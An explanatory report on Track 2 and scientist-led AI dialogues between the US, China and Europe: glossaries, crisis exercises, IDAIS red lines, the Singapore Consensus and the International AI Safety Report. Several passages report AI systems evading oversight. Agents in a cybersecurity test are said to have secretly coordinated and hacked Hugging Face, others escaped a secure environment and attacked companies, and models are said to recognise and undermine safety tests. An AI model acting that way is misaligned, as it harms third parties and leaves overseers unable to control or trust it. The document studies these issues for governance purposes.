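Chris Meserole, who helped launch the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, explained why in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), an online discussion among the dialogue's members. Around 2018, people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race. The program AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human players at the board game Go, and Meserole worried that each country would build up military AI with little idea of what the other intended. He wanted to start with two countries because he believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and reached other countries later.

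In July 2019, CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled that Brookings then proposed a dialogue to CISS's chair, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds. According to the South China Morning Post, these covered which targets and data should be off limits for AI weapons. Conveners of that rank can get senior people to attend and can probably reassure ministries that might otherwise object.

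Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and Australia's Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings. Minderoo's founder, the mining businessman Andrew Forrest, told the audience of the 2025 discussion that his slogan for military AI was "no harm to citizens". A month later he was one of three people who closed the twelfth round in Munich, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Brookings stressed its own independence when it introduced him. Outsiders can't tell how far a donor's interests shape an agenda, though Minderoo is not part of the U.S. or Chinese government.

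Government funding has its own risks, as an earlier series of talks on nuclear weapons showed. Americans and Chinese met 22 times between 2004 and 2019 in Track 1.5 talks that included serving officers. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reports that a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the talks. The agency then stopped paying because Chinese participation was declining and China would not agree to the official nuclear dialogue that Washington wanted. The AI dialogue, which did not depend on Pentagon money, continued through some of the worst years of U.S.-China relations.

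### Choosing the people and the place

The two conveners agree on the participants, topics, format and venue. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the CISS team, including two retired senior colonels from the Chinese military's National Defense University, a professor of military law and the head of a laboratory on human-computer interaction. It also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American team. Its members have included a former chief of AI testing for the US Air Force, academics who study war games, and an Anthropic executive.

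Both sides try to keep the same people from round to round. Xiao said CISS draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who can't all attend every session but meet among themselves between rounds. Newcomers slow the talks down. Roberts found that the nuclear talks lost momentum in later years partly because participants had to go back over core topics for people who had just joined.

*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) says that both think tanks invited official observers. The observers don't negotiate, but the other participants know they are listening. At the tenth round, in Bali, a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped chair the session on terminology, according to CISS (2024). By the strict definition, some rounds were therefore Track 1.5, although both conveners call the whole series Track 2.

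The teams usually meet in a third country, though they met by video during the pandemic. The nuclear talks alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. According to Roberts, the Americans could see Chinese decision-makers directly in Beijing, while Hawaii was less formal and gave both teams the same jet lag. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to the same volume, writes that Chinese participants later had trouble getting American visas and that airport officers harassed several of them. Meeting in Munich or Dubai avoids these problems but gives up the access to officials that Beijing offered.

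### Agenda and papers

More than 30 people attended the two-day Bali meeting in June 2024. They compared 23 terms, heard about the prospects of AI companies in both countries, discussed the official dialogue that had opened in Geneva a month earlier, and planned the next phase of their own talks. They also split into groups to work through a simulated crisis.

Over the years, the talks have shifted from weapons towards the behaviour of advanced AI. In Dubai, the experts ran one exercise on threats from non-state actors and another on AI systems that behave inconsistently (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three months later in Munich, more than 40 people discussed loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or oversee an AI system (CISS, 2026).

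| Round | Date and place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | February 2024, Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10th | June 2024, Bali | 23 terms, companies, the official dialogue, a crisis exercise |
| 12th | February 2025, Munich | Risk terms, ranking of risks, AI in command systems |
| 13th | November 2025, Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14th | February 2026, Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

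Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos setting out its understanding of certain topics. Meserole thought the most valuable memos dealt with failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. He worried that if American planners believed the Chinese didn't understand how AI fails, they would expect China to field unsafe systems quickly and be tempted to skimp on their own testing to keep up. Chinese planners might think the same about the Americans. A memo describing known failures weakens this reasoning by showing that experts on the other side know about them. It doesn't show that the other side's generals do, or that they would wait for a safer system.

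Meserole also credits the teams for publishing nothing about the dialogue in its first few years, which meant nobody had to speak with an audience in mind, and for leaving time for dinners and private conversations. He thought the personal ties formed that way helped the group keep going after its meetings moved to video.

### Scenario exercises

Armed forces disclose few real cases of AI going wrong, so the experts write hypothetical ones. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote many of the American scenarios. Her first cases were short, and she was surprised that the two sides were willing to discuss AI and nuclear use from the first attempt. Later cases involved autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean, and large language models that advise commanders during a battle.

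Schneider deliberately does not reveal which country is which. In the scenario, an accident happens that neither government wanted and that could be the fault of either. The participants then work out what each side would see, how it might misread the event, and what could stop the escalation. When they meet in person, she sometimes puts Americans and Chinese on the same team so they have to manage the crisis together.

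The two sides take turns writing the scenarios. Each team has to decide which dangers it most wants to discuss, and Schneider found that the differences between American and Chinese choices showed what each side feared. She gave no examples in public. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert who played in these games, thought afterwards that AI would give commanders better information faster, but would also add uncertainties that could lead to escalation. He said nearly all the players kept returning to the need for human control.

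Scholars discussing an unnamed country can reach such agreement more easily than officers who have just lost a ship. Schneider's games are suited to finding the point in a crisis at which one side would misread the other, which gives diplomats something specific to fix. She does not claim that the games predict what governments would do.

### The two glossaries

Early on, the teams found that they were using the same words for different things. They set up a working group on terminology, to which CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Xiao and Zhu write that the two sides reached consensus on 25. But according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, by Kahl and his colleague Ryan Hass, for the first terms they discussed, the teams compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies instead of looking for a common one. This produced two parallel glossaries,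 so "consensus" probably means that each side had explained its usage and understood the other's.

CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines a weapon as something that kills enemy forces, destroys their facilities or defends against attack, and divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones. The American experts make no such division in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Their entry for a weapons system, taken from a Pentagon dictionary, includes the personnel, services and means of delivery that the weapon needs to work. If diplomats agreed to ban AI from "offensive weapons", American officials would have to write a definition of the term, while Chinese officials could use the one from CISS.

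The American glossary defines "meaningful human control" in three parts. The operator must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon. The operator must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to know that the action is lawful. Finally, the makers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, so that the control is effective. This definition is far stricter than Bessent's statement after the Shenzhen summit that a human should be "involved" in major military operations.

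The American and Chinese experts next exchanged 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American text defines an "existential" risk as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. For a "catastrophic" risk, the same thresholds apply to a single nation. Many writers on AI reserve "existential" for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover, so a Chinese reader who assumed that meaning would badly misunderstand the Americans.

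Brookings published the first American terms in August 2024, nine more in March 2025, and one in January 2026. It warns that none of the definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them. Xiao and Zhu report that the two sides still disagreed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, which could matter a great deal in a treaty on autonomous weapons. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, finds even such disagreements useful because they show where the two sides perceive risks differently.

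### Private reports and public proposals

Xiao and Zhu write that the think tanks submit summary reports to government departments after the meetings. The public gets much less, since CISS usually posts only some photographs and a few paragraphs that list the topics but include hardly any of the arguments. Hass and Kahl gave more detail in spring 2024. They reported that the teams agreed AI-enabled weapons should comply with the law of war, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The teams also agreed that humans should exercise appropriate oversight of such weapons and must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in Lima that November.

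Individual members have published more detailed ideas under their own names. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: the cause, a military system's action, the effect of that action, and a state's response. The cause may be a technical failure, such as a model error or a distorted signal, or a government's deliberate, accidental or unauthorised use of the system. Since governments cannot regulate every possible cause at once, she offers three ways to rank them. Governments could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause one, or start with the systems closest to deployment.

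None of these approaches works well alone. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, that any count of scenarios will be incomplete, and that forecasts of deployment need constant revision. Sun Chenghao of CISS would start with the systems nearest to deployment and keep watching the others in case an immature technology suddenly becomes usable.

Kahl is more worried about verification. An inspector can count missiles, but can't easily tell by looking at a drone whether it runs AI software, or whether a program on a civilian network has a military purpose. Letting a rival look closely enough to find out could expose weaknesses or help its spies. He therefore proposes steps that need little or no inspection:

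- a joint classification of failures and incidents
- notice of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as drone swarms
- an exchange of testing principles, without the code
- a pledge that a human will authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in routine encounters
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems
- checks that a voice or text on an official crisis channel is genuine

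Xiao supports dialogue on such measures but thinks rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward. She sees a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and she counts American export controls among the causes. Kahl's steps are meant for two countries that distrust each other, and his colleague R. David Edelman has said that the dialogue itself rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao's view implies that the governments must ease the wider rivalry before technical measures can last, while Kahl and Edelman's implies that the two countries can adopt some of the measures now. Cold War history supports the Americans on this point, since Washington and Moscow agreed on hotlines and incident notices while aiming missiles at each other.

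### The talks between China and Europe

CISS and HD held four rounds with Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. They wanted to understand the security risks of military AI, find confidence-building measures to prevent unintended escalation, and look for ways China and Europe could work together on governing AI. The second round was held online in May 2024, the third in Seoul that September, and the fourth in Munich in February 2025, a day before the US-China round in the same city. This timing let the Chinese experts attend both Munich rounds on one trip and bring fresh impressions from the first to the second.

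The experts first sorted risks into categories, then discussed cases. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) outlines two. In the maritime case, an AI decision-support system, which assesses a situation and advises a commander, misidentifies a civilian vessel. The participants traced the danger through several stages. Poor or biased training data can cause the misidentification, and a commander who trusts the system too much, or has too little time, may accept it. The agencies and countries involved then have no standard way to tell each other what happened, so the incident can grow.

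A human is in charge throughout this case, but nobody catches the mistake. Sun makes the same objection to many systems that nominally keep a human in control, because the person often only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. The experts therefore recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for judgment. They did not specify which stages, or how a navy should slow down when the other side's systems are fast.

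The land case concerned who is responsible when AI-enabled weapons cause unintended harm in a conflict zone. The fault might lie with the algorithm, the operator, or the people who oversaw the decision. The participants distinguished the technical standards that designers should meet from the policies that armed forces should follow in the field. According to CISS (2024), they agreed at the Seoul round that AI may change how wars are fought but does not change the basic principles of the laws of war, and they called for stricter standards for identifying targets.

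CISS and HD recommend building confidence in stages. Governments would first address technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and would also share information about vulnerabilities and incidents. The two organisations want the expert talks to continue regularly, with people from defence and foreign policy institutions as observers, which would move the series towards Track 1.5. Their recommendations are much more general than Kahl's. They also mention differences between the Chinese and European experts without explaining them. CISS (2026) reports that a fifth round, in February 2026, covered the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors.

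### The Thailand meeting

The group that met in Thailand started from broad principles, which a former senior US official told DefenseScoop was the usual Chinese approach. The Americans wanted to test such principles against cases. In one role-play, a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" hits the other country's aircraft and kills the pilot. The country that fired insists that its algorithm made a mistake. The players soon saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this, even if it were true. The excuse would be credible only if the government had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The former official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese".

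The group therefore took up testing and accident investigation. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's investigators examine its military accidents. The experts wanted standards under which each country could investigate its own accidents, find the cause, and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The weakness is that each country would still have to trust the other's findings.

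The Americans hoped to finish a set of testing standards in Thailand. These are probably the 22 practices in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed that December after nearly two years of work. In these voluntary recommendations, the experts ask armed forces to test AI in conditions as close as possible to real operations, keep testing it after deployment, and look for new hazards before moving a system to a different setting. They also ask governments to publish parts of their testing methods and consider standards for investigating serious incidents.

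Shanahan, the retired general in the group, recalled that the earlier work on definitions had taken a long time. The Americans would say "system" where the Chinese term translated as "platform", and the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote their meanings down. They were also drafting a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons at the time. This may be the draft in the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, which came out of a two-year consultation with Chinese, American and other experts that was meant to get away from public positions.

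### Are the participants independent?

Critics object that the Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Scholars complained in a 2018 Hoover Institution report that Chinese think tanks and universities needed central government approval to host foreigners, and that officials vetted the topics and the foreign guests. CISS does research for several ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. One member of its team holds a post at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which foreign researchers generally link to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

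The Chinese participants' publications partly support the critics. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" but asks nothing comparable of Beijing. Qi Haotian of Peking University is more even-handed in the same collection, writing that both countries want to use the technology to change things to their own advantage. The Chinese experts also disagree in public. In the 2025 discussion, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in all areas), and Xiao pointed out that some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. But Lu notes that China's strategic documents don't use the concept, so neither was contradicting official policy.

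Defenders of the talks reply that participants are useful because of their ties to the government. Chinese scholars sit on advisory bodies and carry out commissioned studies, and some think-tank experts brief the Politburo or work in government on secondment, according to War on the Rocks. The former US official in the Thailand group assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, and didn't mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, and a report through intelligence channels would arrive sooner.

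This answer is good for getting a message to Beijing but less so for learning what Chinese experts really think, since a participant who expects a colleague to report on the conversation has good reason to stay close to the official line. The nuclear talks suggest that participants become more open over time. Roberts recalls that those in the first meetings often recited national positions everyone already knew, "and not exclusively on the Chinese side". In the second phase, both teams revealed more about the debates among their own experts.

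Former American officials are close to their government too, so Chinese participants who suspect that they speak for Washington will sometimes be partly right. In early November 2023, a week before Biden met Xi, half a dozen senior retired US officers met their Chinese counterparts in Beijing. The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side. Kahl left the Pentagon in 2023 and was leading the Brookings team while the administration he had served was still in office.

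Chinese participants still risk more than American ones. Former American officials can criticise the Pentagon in print and hold another dialogue the following month if a private donor pays for it, whereas a Chinese institute that loses official approval may be unable to hold any more dialogues. Americans have a milder reason for caution, because many hope to return to government and a future administration may look at what they said.

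## Talks led by scientists

Scientists who hold unofficial talks on AI get their standing from having built the technology or studied it for decades, and they usually produce a short, signed public statement. The security experts who meet through Brookings and CISS, by contrast, publish little and are valued partly for the government posts they used to hold. The best-known series of scientist-led talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has met five times since 2023. Many of the same scientists also contribute to two government-backed projects: the Singapore Consensus, which sets out a research agenda, and the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence.

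Retired officers value deniability, which lets them try out an idea in a closed session and drop it later. Scientists who sign a statement give this up, because they must defend the text afterwards. All the signatories also have to accept the same wording, so readers can't see where they disagreed. The Brookings and CISS glossaries reveal more of the differences because each side printed its own definitions.

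### The five IDAIS meetings

Four professors founded IDAIS: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the founders wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, organised the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the others. According to the IDAIS website, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

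| Date | Place | Organisers | Signatories besides the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Max Tegmark, Dawn Song, Zeng Yi and others |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, the head of Zhipu AI and others |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and others |
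| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hinton, Fu Ying, Dan Hendrycks and others |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Other AI researchers and governance experts |

The first meeting almost certainly took place at Ditchley Park. The organisers' press release, Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places it there, and Ditchley's foundation was one of the partners. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places it at Bletchley Park, probably because governments opened their own summit there the day after the release came out on 31 October. The IDAIS website also gives 31 October as the date of the meeting, but the release says it took place "earlier this month".

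### From a warning to five red lines

At Ditchley, 19 people signed a statement that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Under their proposal, anyone running a system that crossed a "clear red line", a term they did not define, would have to shut down the system and every copy of it at once.

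They did so in Beijing five months later. Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined them, as did Fu Ying, who had led the Chinese side of the talks with Brookings. Senior people from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance also signed. The five rules below paraphrase IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The right-hand column describes a problem with each.

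| Red line | What no AI system should do | What a tester would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or build a system as able as itself, without explicit human approval and help | How much human help is enough when a company has automated most of the work |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly" increase its power and influence | What is undue |
| Weapon development | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much a person could have done without it |
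| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How to find deception that works |

The signatories wanted to enforce these rules partly by making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI regulations. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, through thorough testing or, where possible, mathematical proof. The day after the scientists agreed the text, they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which does not name the officials.

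The World Economic Forum (2025), which refers to the Beijing statement, distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own. The statement's list covers both. A company can enforce a rule about users by cutting off someone who asks for help with a nerve agent, but to enforce a rule about a model's own behaviour, it first has to find out how the model behaves when nobody seems to be watching.

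### Testing the line on cyberattacks

The Beijing rule on cyberattacks covers what a model is able to do, so a model that could carry out a seriously costly attack without human direction would break the rule even if it never attacked anyone. Its developer could test for this by giving the model a copy of a real network and watching whether it breaks in. If it succeeds, the testers still have to estimate what the same attack would cost a real victim, and the signatories gave no figure for what counts as serious. The testers learn less if the model fails, because they may have set up the test badly or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

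In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had secretly communicated and worked together beforehand. They also report that Anthropic's agents had escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies.

The agents seem to have acted autonomously in any ordinary sense, but it is less clear that they crossed the Beijing line. If the test is the damage they caused, somebody has to decide how much damage counts as serious. If the test is the damage they could have caused to a less well-defended victim, they probably did cross it. This second reading fits the word "able" better. Either way, the evidence came from an incident and its investigation, whereas the signatories had wanted developers to prove in advance that such an incident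 could not happen.

A government is less able to test a model than its developer is, because it needs skilled staff and the company's permission to test the model thoroughly. A rival government can test open-weight models and try released closed models as an ordinary customer, but it cannot test a model that an American or Chinese laboratory has not released. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 leading models against its own red lines and early-warning signs, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Because many of the strongest Chinese models are open and the strongest American ones are closed, Washington could check Chinese compliance more easily than Beijing could check American compliance.

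The rule on deception has its own flaw, because a model breaks it only by misleading its designers consistently, in which case they don't know it is happening. Investigators with better tools might discover the deception later, but nobody could rely on the rule for a timely warning.

### Venice and Shanghai

The Venice meeting discussed enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write such cases. Governments could require independent experts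 to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

This would partly solve the detection problem, since regulators would no longer have to catch a model misbehaving. But governments would still have to trust each other's regulators. The signatories therefore wanted independent funds to pay for research into ways to check developers' and states' claims without exposing their secrets, possibly with mechanisms built into AI chips. They also proposed an international body where national safety authorities could agree on registration, incident reports and contingency plans.

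Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. He called the Venice text historic, as the first East-West scientific consensus on regulating AI as a global public good, but the Ditchley signatories had already called AI safety "a global public good" a year earlier. The Venice text's new contribution was its detail about enforcement. The news site Futurism complained that the signatories explained what to do about the risks but were relatively vague about the risks themselves. This is true of the Venice text on its own, but the text relies on the Beijing list to define the dangers.

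Policymakers joined part of the Venice meeting, and one signatory, Ong Chen Hui, was a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). This made it a Track 1.5 meeting by the strict definition, although IDAIS presents its statements as the work of scientists.

Earlier statements had treated the main danger as a future one, but in Shanghai the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted that this sentence conveyed more urgency than earlier texts, though much of the rest echoed them. The signatories again asked developers to test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. They also asked for more research on systems that are safe by design, instead of relying on safeguards added at the end.

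Third, they asked for global, "verifiable" red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The Beijing list had mostly described what AI must never do and deferred the question of how to measure it. The Shanghai signatories included Wei Kai, a director at a research institute under China's industry ministry, and Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. People in such positions could help turn a general rule into a test, but the public summary of the statement does not contain such a test.

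### London turns to misuse

In London the scientists worried mainly about what people might do with AI. Their statement, printed in both languages in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that non-state actors with very little capacity of their own will gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. It describes AI systems that do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The signatories thought some damage was already likely because governments had prepared too slowly.

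They expected the threat of biological misuse to develop more slowly. They wrote that in two years, leading models had gone from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on open questions and laboratory troubleshooting. As of mid-2025, the evidence showed only that models could help people without training with some steps of laboratory work. A person who gets good advice from a model still has to grow and handle a pathogen, so a biological attack by an amateur is a less immediate threat than a cyberattack.

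The recommendations are more practical than those of earlier meetings. On cyberattacks, the scientists asked governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a "legal compact" because voluntary promises were not enough. Trusted defenders would get early access to repair flaws before attackers found them. On biology, the scientists asked developers to remove the most dangerous knowledge from training data, and governments to require companies that synthesise DNA and RNA to screen all orders.

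They named the United States and China in particular as responsible for coordinating this. Neither government would have to accuse the other to act on the advice, since the attackers the signatories had in mind were terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, because a company cannot recall one after release. Yao and Zhang signed even though Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models and would bear more of the burden.

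The London text does not mention red lines or repeat the demand for a third of research spending, which the scientists had made in some form at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice. It mentions loss of control over AI, the main subject in Shanghai, only as a later danger, of which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The scientists may have judged that governments would act sooner on cyberattacks against hospitals than on deceptive AI systems. They may also have found it awkward to repeat the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, because their own description of current systems suggests that some had already reached it.

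The two official versions also differ in places. The English text refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese text refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error. A difference in the footnote defining non-state actors matters more. In English, the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and ability to misuse AI. In Chinese, it means actors without authorisation from a government. A private hacking firm that works for an intelligence service would therefore seem to be a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. Scientists can accept this ambiguity, but negotiators would have to resolve it before they promised to keep powerful models from such groups.

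### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government invited scientists to agree on the narrower question of which AI safety research is most urgent. It held the first meeting in April 2025 and the second on 18–19 May 2026, and the resulting reports are known as the Singapore Consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance, and of government bodies in Britain, South Korea and India. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) provided a member of the steering committee and most of the secretariat.

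The contributors write as individuals and describe the result as "not a policy document". That probably makes it easier for a company researcher or a civil servant to take part, since nobody has to endorse a ban or a treaty. The approach also rests on the argument that, although companies and countries compete to make AI more capable, research on managing its risks is often useful to all of them, and they lose little by sharing it, at least where it does not reveal sensitive intellectual property.

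The 2025 report divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also gives more attention to two problems:

- Open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can strip out their safeguards.
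- Models increasingly recognise and undermine safety tests, while developers hand more of the testing to other AI systems.

A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents. For instance, an agent should have only the access its task requires, and a person should be able to interrupt it.

Casper and Mindermann concede that better research will not be enough. They write that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The Singapore Consensus can help a government decide which research to fund, but the IDAIS statements contain more on what to require of companies.

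### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report as a common account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel gives only technical comments, and the writers decide which to accept. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

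Governments have less control over the AI report than over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. A state can suggest changes but cannot veto a finding. In return, the AI report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

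China nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition. The United States, whose Commerce Department was named in the 2025 edition, is missing from the list. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. It gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a reporter's questions. The government may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. Its later vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI fits the second explanation better, but does not prove it.

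The decision had little effect on the science, since researchers from Harvard, Stanford and MIT still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed it. It could affect diplomacy more, because American officials can now treat the report as someone else's when a Chinese or European counterpart cites it.

### Who signs

One objection to the IDAIS statements is that the conveners invite people who already agree with them. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence as "complete B.S." He did not sign any of the first four statements. Someone who read only those statements would not learn that leading scientists disagree about whether AI poses such a threat.

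The conveners do not seem to have answered the objection directly, but a guide for organisers co-written by Fynn Heide, later head of the Safe AI Forum, offers an indirect answer. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) treats such events as a way to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. By that standard, organisers need not represent the whole field, and someone who considers the risks imaginary would contribute little. This is a reasonable way to choose participants for a working meeting, but a weaker basis for calling the result a scientific consensus, as the organisers do.

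Gardels defends the signatories as "disinterested scientists" with the moral weight to restrain companies and governments. Most of them are academics, but Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic employee signed in Venice and Shanghai. Both companies could gain or lose a good deal from the rules the signatories proposed.

The scientists' projects also involve many of the same people. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the other three are senior advisers to it. He also co-chairs, with the journalist Maria Ressa, the UN's scientific panel, which published its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late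 to act. Bengio and colleagues had described much the same dilemma five months earlier. Because of this overlap, the same warning in several of these documents does not amount to several independent opinions.

The charge of selection applies less to the International AI Safety Report than to the IDAIS statements. The report's senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and its writing group includes his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor. Both are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology and that fears of superintelligence are overdone. Neither has to agree with every sentence, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it.

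## Talks that involve AI companies

Scientists and retired officials can warn about a dangerous model, but only its developer can test it freely before release and decide to hold it back. Governments often get access to a model late. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, American developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access before a release.

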